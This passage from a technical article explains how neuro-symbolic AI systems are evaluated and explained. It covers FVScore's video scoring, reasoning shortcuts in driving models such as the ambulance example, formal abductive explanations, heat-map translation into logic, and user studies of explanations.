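Missing sounds are a bigger gap, because FVScore creates a synchronization requirement only for sounds it has detected. If a heavy box lands silently, there is no synchronization requirement for the missing sound. The paper's formula gives an area with no propositions a score of 1, so a video in which FVScore detects no sound would get a perfect synchronization score. If the prompt asked for the sound, its absence would instead lower the score for matching the prompt.

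### A language model decides what counts

Calibration assigns each proposition a weight of 1 if people would notice and care about its violation, and 0 if they wouldn't. Suppose five physical rules score 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, which averages 0.78. If the model gives the last rule a weight of 0, the average rises to 0.925. If it instead gives a weight of 0 to a rule that scored 1, the average falls to 0.725.

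Calibration does more for plausibility than the rules themselves. It raises FVScore's correlation from 0.326, only slightly above VISTA's 0.294, to 0.558. With four other language models, calibration raised 12 of 15 correlations and lowered the other three.

The model makes these decisions from text, without the video. In the paper's example, a missing shadow might go unnoticed in a fast action scene but be glaring in a close-up, and the wording of a rule about shadows may not show which case applies. The model also gets up to 40 examples to learn from, with negligible violations taken from highly rated videos and significant ones from poorly rated videos. This method is rough, since a bad video can also contain trivial flaws.

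In a test on 150 propositions that three people had labelled, calibration had a recall of 90%, so it dismissed about one in ten of the failures that people considered significant. A dismissed failure does not affect the score or appear in the report.

The report itself may leave out more, because FVScore instructs the model to set aside any finding that it considers incorrect, irrelevant or impossible to assess. The instructions mention a report that treats a bird's plumage and wingspan as separate objects, each of which loses consistency. Leaving out such findings makes the report easier to read, but they have already affected the score, so the reader would see a low consistency score and no reason for it. The instructions also forbid the model to mention scores and let it take reasons from the video as well as from the recorded findings.

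So the report is a written rationale based on a real trace. A faithful explanation of the score would be the trace itself, with every proposition, its confidences and its weight. A trace can be specific enough for anyone to check by pausing the video. For one countdown, FVScore recorded that the display went from 00:02 to 00:01 and then to 00:05.

### Who checked the reports

Do and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the reports of different systems in pairs. Averaged over all the other systems and tests, the win rate of FVScore's reports exceeded their loss rate by 32.7 percentage points for accuracy and by 40.8 for both groundedness (tying claims to specific moments) and completeness.

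On 150 comparisons, Gemini agreed with the majority of three annotators 79.0% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (80.0%), which supports using it as the judge. But the researchers give no separate figure for reports about sound. The same model failed to notice most muted soundtracks in the study by Wen and colleagues, so its verdicts on those reports deserve less trust.

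Length may also have contributed to FVScore's lead, since its reports averaged 460 tokens (words or parts of words) and its rivals' averaged between 123 and 324. The researchers therefore repeated one FVBench comparison, about the match between video and prompt, with all reports at around 500 tokens. FVScore's average lead fell from 47.9 to 35.8 points. Its lead in accuracy over Self-Refine, in which a model revises its own critique, fell from 40.2 to 7.6.

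Three annotators also checked the propositions for 150 videos directly. They judged 96.0% to 97.1% of those from the prompt to be correct, and 82.6% to 88.9% of the unstated requirements, so a report based on ten of these requirements would include one or two incorrect ones. The annotators agreed only modestly on these requirements (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which suggests that people differ on what a video has to obey. Another group of people found that FVScore nearly always chose a suitable tool, though it did so least often for motion (80% to 89%).

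None of these checks measured FVScore's concept accuracy, which is how often its verdicts are right, for example whether the door really was closed when FVScore recorded it as closed. The paper also doesn't measure how close the reported times are to the real ones. Zhang and colleagues show how to do this for an event with a start and an end, by dividing the time that the reported and real intervals share by the total time they cover together. If the door moves from 3.2 to 5.2 seconds and a report gives 4.2 to 6.2, the intervals share one second out of three, for a score of 0.33.

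Agreement with human ratings can't replace such measurements. In one video of a warehouse, a mechanical arm misses a box, which flips over and changes size. A language model that judged the video as a whole gave it 1.00 for plausibility, FVScore gave it 0.39, and the human rating was 0.35. The researchers confirm that FVScore found real faults in this case. For most of the 400 videos, though, the paper compares only the scores, and FVScore and human raters can give a video similar scores because of different faults.

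## Right driving decisions for wrong reasons

A correct decision can rest on the wrong facts, as a score from FVScore can. This can happen when developers train a neuro-symbolic system's network only on final answers. Researchers have studied this problem with BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images for which a system must decide whether a car may move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Each image has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and written rules connect them to the four actions.

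### A red light that isn't there

In a simplified driving task, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and go otherwise. Developers usually train such a system on images labelled only with the correct decision, "stop" or "go", because labelling every concept is expensive. The network must therefore learn when to output "pedestrian" and "red light" using only feedback on whether the decision was right.

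Suppose the network learns to report a red light whenever the image contains a red light or a person on the road, and never reports a pedestrian. When a woman crosses at a green light, the network reports a red light, the executor applies the rule, and the car stops. Every other decision under this rule is also right, so nothing in training corrects the network. The system's explanation for stopping is "red light, therefore stop", although the image contains no red light. The derivation is still valid, and it is faithful in that the executor did compute "stop" from the concept called "red light".

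This is a reasoning shortcut, like the parcel that stood for a courier's uniform, because training rewards the wrong meaning as much as the right one.

In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (revised August 2026), Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts matter when people read the explanations or use the concepts for something else, but not when they need only correct decisions.

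### The same network in an ambulance

One of their examples of reuse is an autonomous ambulance. Its emergency rule allows it to proceed, even at a red light, if there are no pedestrians on the road. If a manufacturer installs the network described above in the ambulance, it produces these decisions:

| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | go | go |
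| red light | red light | stop | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | go |
| pedestrian and red light | red light | stop | go |

In the last two rows, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian. Both rules are sensible, and the executor applies them correctly. Testing the network under the ordinary rule would not have revealed the danger, however many images the test included.

A formal safety proof could also miss it. Engineers can use software to prove statements such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian", but Marconato and colleagues note that the proof has to take its definition of a pedestrian from a trained network. If that is the network in the table, the proof succeeds only because the network never reports a pedestrian, so no case can violate the statement.

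### Twenty-seven ways to decide perfectly

For two concepts, we can count every such misunderstanding. The pair (1, 0) means a pedestrian and no red light, (0, 1) means a red light and no pedestrian, and so on. A mapping specifies which pair the network outputs for each of the four true situations. Without restrictions, the network could output any of the four pairs in each situation, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 mappings.

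Suppose the training images include all four situations. The empty road, (0, 0), requires "go". Only the report (0, 0) leads to "go", so the network has one choice. The other three situations require "stop", and each of the reports (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) leads to it, so the network has three choices for each situation. The number of mappings that give perfect decisions is therefore:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

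One of the 27 mappings is the intended one, which represents every situation as it is, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. Adding images doesn't reduce the number of shortcuts, because the data already cover every situation.

Under the emergency rule, a mapping is unsafe if it reports (0, 1), a red light alone, when a pedestrian is present. Two situations include a pedestrian, and for each of them two of the three possible reports are safe. All three reports are safe for the remaining "stop" situation, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 mappings are safe and 15 are not. Eight of the safe mappings report a pedestrian when there is only a red light, which would make the ambulance stop unnecessarily, so only four of the 27 give correct decisions under both rules.

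The count changes if the network computes each concept only from its own true factor, meaning that its report about pedestrians can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and its report about red lights only on whether there is a red light. Each report can then follow one of four patterns: always yes, always no, the truth, or its opposite. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 mappings, and the training images eliminate all but one:

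- The empty road requires "go", so the network must report no pedestrian when there is none, and no red light when there is none.
- A pedestrian without a red light requires "stop". The network already has to report no red light here, so it must report the pedestrian.
- A red light without a pedestrian also requires "stop", so by the same argument the network must report the red light.

Only the intended mapping remains, but this depends on specifying which factor belongs to which concept. If each concept may depend on either factor, the network can also swap the two names throughout and still make every decision correctly.

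The result also holds only if the training data includes the right images. If pedestrians appear only at red lights in the training data, a network that never reports them would make no mistakes in training. It would then drive on when somebody crosses at a green light.

### The definition and its four causes

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave a general formula for this count. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the answer that the rules give for a combination. Then:

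number of perfect mappings = Σ over all α of 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as an unintended mapping that the chosen kind of network can learn and that gives the right answer for every combination in the data.

Shortcuts have four causes, three of which are visible in the formula. The first is the rules, because a rule that gives the same answer for many combinations of concepts lets the network use any of them to reach that answer. The "or" rule gives "stop" for three of the four combinations. If the task were instead to output twice the first concept plus the second, the answers would be 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each would correspond to only one combination. The second cause is the training data, which may lack some combinations. The third is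 the architecture, which determines the mappings that the network can learn. The fourth is the training objective, which determines what counts as success and, in the example, rewards only correct decisions.

Replacing the reasoning software doesn't help. Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a method that works with degrees of truth, and showed that certain shortcuts affect all three. In the overview, they add that every such system that applies the rules correctly to definite facts has the same number of shortcuts in which the network always gives a definite report.

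### When correct concepts can be guaranteed

The main negative result is that training on answers alone can't guarantee correct concepts if the network can learn any mapping and the rules allow different combinations of concepts to produce the same answer. Even with unlimited, error-free data, the network can make perfect decisions using arbitrarily wrong concepts.

The main positive result applies when only the intended mapping gives perfect answers. If the system also reaches perfect answers, its concepts must be correct. The proof requires that the system score lower when it splits its belief between combinations with different answers than when it is certain. DeepProbLog meets this condition. If it gives 50% to an empty road and 50% to a pedestrian, it also gives only 50% to "stop", so training pushes it towards one or the other.

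Both results assume that the concepts include everything needed to determine the answer. The guarantee also assumes that each combination of concepts has exactly one correct answer and that the image shows the true concepts unambiguously, which a dashcam image taken in fog may not do.

The overview also covers a guarantee for limited data, which applies when the same network reads each part of the input separately, as with two handwritten digits. The guarantee requires the rules to give different answers for any two different inputs that each repeat a single value, such as 0 and 0 compared with 1 and 1. Addition meets this condition because the sums are 0 and 2, but XOR doesn't because both results are 0. A network that swapped 0 and 1 would still get the XOR of two digits right every time.

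Even when this guarantee holds, the concepts can be much less accurate than the answers. With k parts, the bound on the concept error is proportional to the k-th root of the answer error. For two parts and an answer error of 1%, the bound is 10% times an unknown constant.

### What networks learn in practice

The count shows which mappings earn a perfect score, but not which one a network will learn. To find out, Marconato and colleagues trained the three systems on two small tasks with all combinations in the data, and kept 30 nearly perfect models per system. On the XOR of three digits, every model had learned a shortcut, even though the network received the true digits as input and had nothing to recognize. On the addition of two handwritten digits, the share of models with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

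When the network processed each digit separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. The success on XOR probably depends on having three digits. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere reverses the XOR of three digits, so training penalizes the swap, but it leaves the XOR of two digits unchanged.

On BDD-OIA, the researchers tested only DeepProbLog, because it guarantees that decisions obey the safety rules. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the network's "yes" reports that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

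| Training | Decisions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Decisions, with a push toward varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Decisions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Decisions and concept labels, with the push | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The "push" is an entropy term that rewards the network for using all concept values about equally often across the data. It needs no labels and raised the concept score by almost nine points. Concept labels raised that score by 21 points but lowered the decision score by about three. The decision score may have fallen because labels take away the network's freedom to use "red light" for whatever produces the right decision.

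These decisions are far from perfect, so the formal definition applies only loosely, and some of the wrong concepts must be ordinary recognition errors. Even the network trained only on concept labels scored no more than 60.3, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of the remaining gap to 100. The difference between 39.4 and about 60 is better evidence of shortcuts. The researchers also found that for some actions, the network trained on decisions alone predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was.

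Concept labels did not solve this problem for left turns. The labels wrongly marked the necessary concepts as absent in many images that permit a left turn, so every version of the system learned to report them as absent.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedies act on the four causes. The table shows how many of the 27 mappings each would leave in the example with pedestrians and red lights, according to the researchers' conditions:

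| Remedy | What it requires | Mappings left |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 27 |
| Reconstruction | a second network that redraws the image from the concepts | 6 |
| Several tasks | correct decisions for emergencies as well | 4 |
| Concept labels | labels for all four situations | 1 |
| Separate processing | the location of each object in the image | 1 |
| Expressed uncertainty | several networks, or one that can represent doubt | 27 |

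Reconstruction works because the same report cannot be used to redraw two different situations correctly. The network must therefore give the three "stop" situations three different reports, which it can do in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. It can still swap the names of pedestrians and red lights. Redrawing a street is also much harder than redrawing a digit, and Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for complex real images.

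Training on several tasks can be very effective if the tasks suit each other. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a few pairs of digits, and its concept score was 0.0 when it learned addition, 37.6 when it learned multiplication, and 99.8 when it learned both together.

Learning both the sum and the product of two digits does not always rule out unintended mappings. If the training set has only two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, a network that exchanges 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets both sums and both products right. Marconato and colleagues miss this in the overview, where they write that learning both tasks on these pairs leaves only the intended mapping. Adding the pair 4 and 3 would fix the problem, because only 3 and 4 have a sum of 7 and a product of 12.

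In the driving example, the four mappings that satisfy both rules differ only in whether they report a red light when there is a pedestrian. Neither decision depends on that, so training on both would make the ambulance safe, but its explanations could still mention a red light that isn't there.

Developers can also change the rules, which takes little effort if they know what to add. The overview suggests a rule that red and green lights exclude each other. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever somebody crosses at green. This requires training images of such crossings, and it works in only one direction, since the network could still label a red light as a pedestrian. The remedy isn't available for arithmetic, because changing the rule would change the task.

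Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a complete guarantee may require labels for every combination. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations (2²¹), although the rules exclude some of them. A variant that needs fewer labels has people label a few typical examples of each concept, and the network compares new images with them. In theory, this can match full labelling if the network's internal representations of different concepts form separate clusters.

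Processing objects separately requires less labelling, but the objects have to be located first. On real roads, that usually means using an object detector, which makes its own mistakes. Separate processing is also not sufficient when the training data have gaps. Marconato and colleagues showed this with an addition task that included only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. DeepProbLog processed the digits separately and scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits. Random guessing would have scored higher on the digits, so the network had evidently learned to misread them consistently.

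Concept labels, reconstruction and the entropy term each left that score at 0.1 when used alone, so a developer who tried them one at a time would have concluded that none of them works. Concept labels and the entropy term together raised the score to 88.0, and adding reconstruction raised it to 96.2.

Renaming the concepts after training is an alternative, but it works only if the network distinguishes between them. If the network has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", a few labelled images are enough to detect the swap and reverse it. Renaming cannot separate the two concepts if the network uses "red light" for both.

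In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list ten strategies and record how each has done on several tasks. Four of them, including concept labels, failed to eliminate all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, and nobody has tested the other six on that dataset.

### Networks that disagree about a pedestrian

If shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) presented a method that trains several concept networks one after another. Each new network is trained to make correct decisions while predicting different concepts from the earlier networks. The system then averages the networks' concept predictions.

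Suppose one network calls every pedestrian a red light and another calls every red light a pedestrian. For an image of a pedestrian, averaging their predictions gives 50% for "red light only" and 50% for "pedestrian only". Both lead to "stop", so the decision remains certain while the explanation is uncertain. If all the networks have to learn a third concept correctly, such as a green light, they agree on it and the average stays confident.

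This works only if the system stores the probabilities of whole combinations. If it stored only "pedestrian: 50%" and "red light: 50%" and treated them as independent, it would assign a 25% probability to a road with neither, and the probability of "stop" would drop to 75%. Many neuro-symbolic systems assume independence because it speeds up the calculation. According to the overview, most of these systems therefore cannot express doubt about shortcuts without risking wrong answers.

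On BDD-OIA, plain DeepProbLog scored 72% on decisions and 34% on concepts in the BEARS experiments. It also assigned high confidence to its concept predictions. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.84 for all concepts jointly, where 0 is ideal. BEARS reduced this to 0.58, while an ordinary ensemble, which lacks BEARS's method of making the networks disagree, reduced it only to 0.79. For the concepts behind moving forward and stopping, BEARS reduced the error from 0.75 to 0.14.

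Users cannot tell from a model's confidence in its final answer whether the concepts behind that answer are reliable. On an addition task with handwritten digits, DeepProbLog's calibration error was 0.02 for the sums and 0.69 for the digits. A user who checked only the calibration of the sums would have had no reason to doubt the digits.

BEARS does not correct any concept, and a joint error of 0.58 is still large. Training time grows with the number of networks, although Marconato and colleagues found five to ten sufficient. The method can also miss a shortcut if all the networks learn the same one, because they then agree on a wrong meaning. NeSyDM, a more recent method covered in the overview, uses a single network that can represent combinations of concepts, and it is calibrated at least as well as BEARS.

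Uncertainty estimates can also reduce the number of labels needed. On a test with simple coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects where BEARS's uncertainty was highest. After 50 requests, concept accuracy was above 90%. When they chose objects at random or by plain DeepProbLog's uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at around 75%.

### Looking for shortcuts before training

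Developers can check whether a task permits shortcuts without training a network. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes rsbench, a 2024 suite of test tasks and diagnostic tools. Its countrss tool turns the rules and the available data into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the mappings that give perfect answers. Another program then estimates the number of solutions.

An estimate is necessary because the number of mappings grows extremely fast. Without restrictions, two yes-or-no concepts allow 256 mappings, and three allow 8⁸, or about 16.8 million. To keep the problem manageable, countrss assumes separate processing, so its count could be far too low for a network that processes the whole image at once. A newer method by Takemura and colleagues (2026) tests whether the rules allow only the intended mapping, without counting the others.

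For a trained network, rsbench also measures concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − (number of different combinations reported) / (number of possible combinations)

The network in the ambulance outputs only two of the four combinations, "nothing" and "red light", so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights outputs all four and has a collapse of 0, although it is just as dangerous in an emergency. Calculating collapse also requires concept labels. Without them, developers can train several networks and compare their outputs. Any disagreement reveals a problem, but the networks can all learn the same wrong concepts.

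Foundation models (large pretrained models) might supply the missing labels at low cost. Marconato and colleagues warn that this could add a lot of noise to training, because such models can get even basic concepts wrong. Before further training, VLC's vision-language model got basic concepts wrong in every dashcam image.

A pretrained model could instead serve as the concept network. It can already recognize pedestrians to some extent, which probably makes the intended mapping easier to learn. The overview mentions theoretical limits on the error from shortcuts when the concept network is pretrained. But if developers then train the whole model on decisions alone, and it can still learn any mapping, all 27 mappings still score equally well in training.

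## Two kinds of abductive explanation, and whether people can use them

A complete list of the facts behind an answer can be too long to be useful. A driving system trained on BDD-OIA reports 21 facts per image, and most of them may be irrelevant to a particular decision to stop. One project shortens such lists by finding a few facts that are enough to determine the answer. Another starts from an ordinary image classifier, which reports no facts, and reconstructs a reason for its answer afterwards. Both projects call their explanations "abductive". Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would account for it, for example from wet grass to rain. The two projects use the term very differently, and their explanations deserve different amounts of trust.

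### Facts that settle the answer

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a formal definition. Let v_1 to v_m be the inputs that a system received and c the answer it gave. A set X of these inputs is an abductive explanation if

for every possible input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then the answer for x is c

and if this stops being true when any member of X is removed. In other words, keeping these inputs fixed guarantees the answer whatever happens to the rest, and none of them is superfluous.

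With three yes-or-no facts, the length of the explanation depends heavily on the rule:

| Facts | Rule | Answer | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | or | yes | the first fact, or the second |
| no, no, no | or | no | all three |
| yes, no, no | XOR | yes | all three |

In the first row, the first fact is enough to explain the answer, because the answer stays "yes" as long as that fact is true. The second fact is also enough, so one answer can have several correct explanations. In the last row, no pair of facts is enough, because changing the remaining fact always changes an XOR. The office door behaves like the "or" rule in reverse. Explaining why a visitor counts as expected takes all three facts (uniform, name on the note, spoken name), but a missing uniform is enough to explain why a visitor doesn't.

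An explanation is minimal here if nothing can be left out of it, so a minimal explanation isn't necessarily the smallest one. In one of the paper's examples, a system has to decide whether the handwritten binary number 000 is greater than 101. The first digit of each number is enough to show that it isn't, because a three-digit binary number that begins with 0 is at most 3 and one that begins with 1 is at least 4. The three digits of the first number are also enough, since zero isn't greater than any three-digit binary number, and none of the three can be left out. Both sets are minimal, but one has two digits and the other has three. Paul and colleagues use a solver that finds a smallest set for the rules, but for the full explanation, which also includes pixels, they guarantee only that nothing in it is superfluous.

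### From the rules back to the pixels

The search runs backwards through the system, starting with the rules and treating the networks' outputs as given. In the binary number example, the solver assumes the opposite of the answer, that the first number is greater, and looks for a smallest set of digits that contradicts this assumption. The set it finds consists of the first digit of each number.

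Paul and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a puzzle based on the game Pacman. A 5-by-5 grid contains an actor, a flag and eight ghosts, and the system has to give the length of the actor's shortest ghost-free path to the flag. To explain a length of five, one can remove the ghosts one at a time. If removing a ghost doesn't shorten the path, the explanation can leave it out. The result explains only why the path has at least five steps. To guarantee exactly five, the explanation would also have to specify that the cells along one five-step path are empty, because a ghost there could force a detour.

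The second step explains each remaining report separately, such as why the network read an image as a 0. A program called Marabou, which can prove statements about small neural networks, checks each pixel in turn to see whether it could vary freely without ever changing the report. If so, the explanation drops that pixel. This step could help expose a wrong grounding, since the pixels that force the report "red light" might lie on a pedestrian.

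The order of the search affects the result. A search that starts at the top left drops the upper pixels first, so most of the explanation ends up at the bottom of the image. Paul and colleagues therefore start with dark pixels and those near the edges, so that the explanation tends to lie on the bright strokes of the digit. This looks more sensible to a person, but the odd-looking explanations come with the same guarantee, and a neat explanation isn't evidence that the network recognizes digits as people do.

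### Sizes and running times

The experiments cover three kinds of task: comparing two handwritten binary numbers, deciding whether a row of handwritten digits fits a pattern, and the Pacman puzzle. For comparison, Paul and colleagues used SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each pixel contributed but guarantees nothing. The table shows the average number of pixels in an explanation and, in brackets, the average time in hours, minutes and seconds on a laptop:

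| Task | Pixels in total | Formal, any change | Formal, small changes | Rules, then SHAP | SHAP on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two 3-digit numbers | 4,704 | 1,413 (2:04) | 932 (1:54) | 1,131 (0:01) | 430 (8:55) |
| Pattern in 6 digits | 4,704 | 571 (0:50) | 328 (0:48) | 705 (0:01) | 406 (8:31) |
| Pattern in 10 digits | 7,840 | 1,422 (2:42) | 742 (2:18) | 1,570 (0:01) | 435 (25:53) |
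| Pacman | 10,000 | 1,617 (8:13) | 1,033 (10:04) | 1,728 (0:01) | 456 (20:45:32) |

(For the first task, the paper elsewhere gives the size as 23% of the input, whereas 1,413 pixels would be 30%.)

"Any change" means that the pixels outside the explanation can take any values, including ones that turn the picture into noise. The "small changes" version covers only images close to the original, so it needs fewer pixels but gives a weaker guarantee.

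A small explanation is good only if it includes the inputs the answer depends on. SHAP, applied to the whole system as a black box, gave the smallest explanations on three of these four tasks, but they were scattered over all the digits or cells, and Paul and colleagues conclude that they make no sense.

Most of the useful shortening comes from the rules. In the Pacman puzzle, they reduce the 25 cells to 4.4 on average, or about 1,780 pixels, and the search through the network then removes only about 9% of those pixels. On the six-digit pattern task, the rules leave 1.4 digits on average, and the network search removes roughly half of their pixels. For most users, "these two ghosts, the actor and the flag" would probably be a better explanation than the remaining 1,617 pixels.

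The network search is also the hardest part to scale up. The network that reads the digits has just two hidden layers of ten nodes each. Paul and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks to do the whole tasks, with up to 7,500 nodes in a layer, and these were too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time. A vision-language model with billions of parameters is much larger still. When time is short, the researchers suggest using a method like SHAP for the networks, as in the "Rules, then SHAP" column. The guarantee then covers only the step from the reported facts to the answer.

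### What separate inputs rule out

The method assumes that the networks' inputs are independent, as when every handwritten digit is its own image. The office door example would fit, because the camera image, the delivery note and the recording go to different networks. But many of the systems in earlier sections wouldn't fit. NS-VQA processes each object together with the whole picture, VLC's vision-language model names all the shapes at once, and the 21 driving facts come from the same dashcam image.

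The guarantee that the explanation forces the answer doesn't depend on the assumption of separate inputs. If some pixels force the report "pedestrian" and others force "road not clear", then all of them together force both. But the first group might already force both reports, which would make the second group unnecessary. Without separate inputs, there is therefore no guarantee that every part of the explanation is needed. The search also becomes much harder, because it has to deal with a network that reads the whole image instead of one small piece. Paul and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

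### A heat map translated into logic

In *Bridging Explanations and Logics*, Schuler, Scotti and colleagues propose a way to explain classifiers that have no rules. Their framework, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has four parts. A neural network classifies an image, and an existing method such as Grad-CAM makes a heat map. A multimodal language model then translates the heat map into logical facts, and a logic program combines these facts with general knowledge to find a likely reason for the classification. The language model could also translate a textual explanation instead of a heat map.

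In their example, the network has classified a picture as a cat, and the heat map highlights the ears. The language model turns this into facts with probabilities, for instance 0.95 for "pointy ears are highlighted". A knowledge base adds how typical each feature is of cats and dogs. The program needs only one rule:

explains(Feature, Animal) if highlighted(Feature) and has(Animal, Feature)

It multiplies the two probabilities. The paper prints the result for pointy ears, and the other two follow from its numbers:

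| Feature | Highlighted | Typical of cats | Explains "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointy ears | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| whiskers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| round ears | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The explanation is that the network chose "cat" because the picture shows pointy ears, which are characteristic of cats. The value 0.855 is the probability that pointy ears are both highlighted and typical of cats, if the two are independent. It isn't the probability that the network relied on pointy ears.

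The paper contains no evaluation. Separately, the group ran the pipeline on 66 images, which included foxes, tigers and wolves although the classifier's only classes were cat and dog. For the 12 wolves, the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.461, while the logic program gave it 0.063. The group presents this as reasoning that detects and corrects a shortcut. For the 15 dogs, however, the program gave the right answer a slightly lower probability than the classifier did (0.597 against 0.643), and for the foxes it gave "cat" an even higher probability than the classifier did.

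These figures also don't measure faithfulness. When the program rejects "cat" for a wolf, it acts as a second classifier that disagrees with the first. The disagreement can be a useful warning that the first classifier may be wrong, but it can't explain why that classifier had "cat" as a candidate.

### Where the classifier's reason can get lost

The logic program applies its rule exactly, so any misstatement has to come from an earlier step or from the knowledge base.

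Grad-CAM may highlight a region that had little influence on the decision. Erasing the ears and classifying the picture again would be a simple test, but the framework doesn't include one.

The translation is riskier, because a heat map shows where the network was sensitive but not what it detected there. The highlighted patch contains the shape of the ears, but also fur and perhaps some of the carpet behind them. If the network had learned to recognize cats by fur texture, the map could look the same, and the language model would probably still write "pointy ears", as a person would. Schuler and colleagues warn that the language model may invent content, which could lead the program to unsound conclusions. Mistakenly naming the ears is harder to notice than invented content, because the cat does have pointy ears.

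The knowledge base biases the explanation towards sensible reasons. Suppose a network calls an animal a cat, and the translated heat map gives 0.8 for round ears and 0.3 for whiskers. With the values above, round ears get 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and whiskers get 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the program would offer whiskers as the best explanation, even though the heat map scores the ears much higher. A strange reason, like a sofa that appears in most of the cat photographs, may not be in the knowledge base. This is a serious weakness, because developers most need to find the strange reasons.

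The explanations by Paul and colleagues don't have this problem. If their network misclassifies a 0 as a 1, the explanation includes the misclassified digit, because it led to the answer. Their guarantee covers the whole system, at least as the solver and Marabou model it, though it doesn't show that the facts are true. However, their method requires a system with explicit rules and small networks, whereas the Karlsruhe framework can be attached to almost any classifier.

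### The smallest change that flips an answer

Research on visual question answering uses abduction in another way. *A Logic-based Approach to Contrastive Explainability for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Geibinger and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of NS-VQA that explains why it gave one answer and not another. The system searches for the smallest change to the scene that would produce the other answer. It can add, remove or move an object, or change a property such as its colour, and the user can set how much each kind of change counts.

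In one example, the question is whether the number of rubber objects to the left of the cube equals the number of metal cylinders. There is one of each, so the answer is "yes". The rubber object is only just to the left of the cube, so moving the cube 50 pixels to the left would leave no rubber objects on that side and change the answer to "no". This move is one explanation of why the answer isn't "no".

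This kind of explanation can be short when a sufficient set of facts is long. Under XOR, guaranteeing the answer takes all the facts, but changing any one of them flips it. The opposite is true of "or" with two true facts, since either fact alone guarantees the answer but both must change to flip it.

Eiter and colleagues generated explanations for 5,000 questions about CLEVR scenes, including some new and harder types. Most explanations needed one or two changes and none needed more than five. The search took 6.4 seconds on average, though the slowest took more than five minutes.

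They also describe a variant that can change only the properties the object detector is unsure about. If such a change flips the answer, a person should check that object. Both of their examples include a blurred object, but the answer depends on it in only one. This variant could help a user more than a full trace, because it identifies the one fact worth checking against the picture.

In *Explainable Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering via Logic-Based Reasoning*, Eiter, Hadl and colleagues (2025) moved to real photographs from GQA. A large language model interprets the questions, and logical rules derive the answers. The system can also explain an opaque model's answer. As with the Karlsruhe framework, the explanation shows how the rules could support the answer, but the opaque model may have reached it another way.

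### What people could do with explanations

A non-exhaustive literature search found no controlled study in which people used exactly executed rules or contrastive logical explanations of an image model. Eiter, Geibinger and colleagues checked samples of their explanations themselves and left user studies to future work. Stan and colleagues also found few studies with human participants in their review, and recommend such studies for high-stakes uses. The closest evidence comes from related kinds of explanation.

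People can read short rules, at least when the input is a table of numbers. In a study for *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine participants used 20 rules that approximated a small neural network trained on diabetes data. They completed 12 tasks in about 15 minutes and were right most of the time, although one had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold at the same time. The study tested whether people could follow the rules, which is easier than judging whether a system has misread an image.

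Program traces did less well in a test of predictions. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) describes a system that answers CLEVR questions with a sequence of neural modules, similar to IEP. People saw the module outputs for each step, together with the words and image regions that the system focused on. In one test, they rated how clear the steps were on a scale from 1 to 4. In another, they had to predict whether the hidden answer was right, where guessing would give 50%:

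| System | Clarity | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained on expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% |
| Modules, without expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% |
| MAC, which has no modules | 2.46 | 56.5% |

The margin of error for the predictions is about seven points, so only the 62.5% is clearly better than guessing. The system that had learned to imitate expert layouts (the orders in which the modules run) was rated the clearest but didn't help people notice its failures. The researchers suspect that its steps were intuitive but weren't how it actually solved the problem. An exact executor would rule out this mismatch, but people might still overlook a wrong fact in a trace that is easy to follow.

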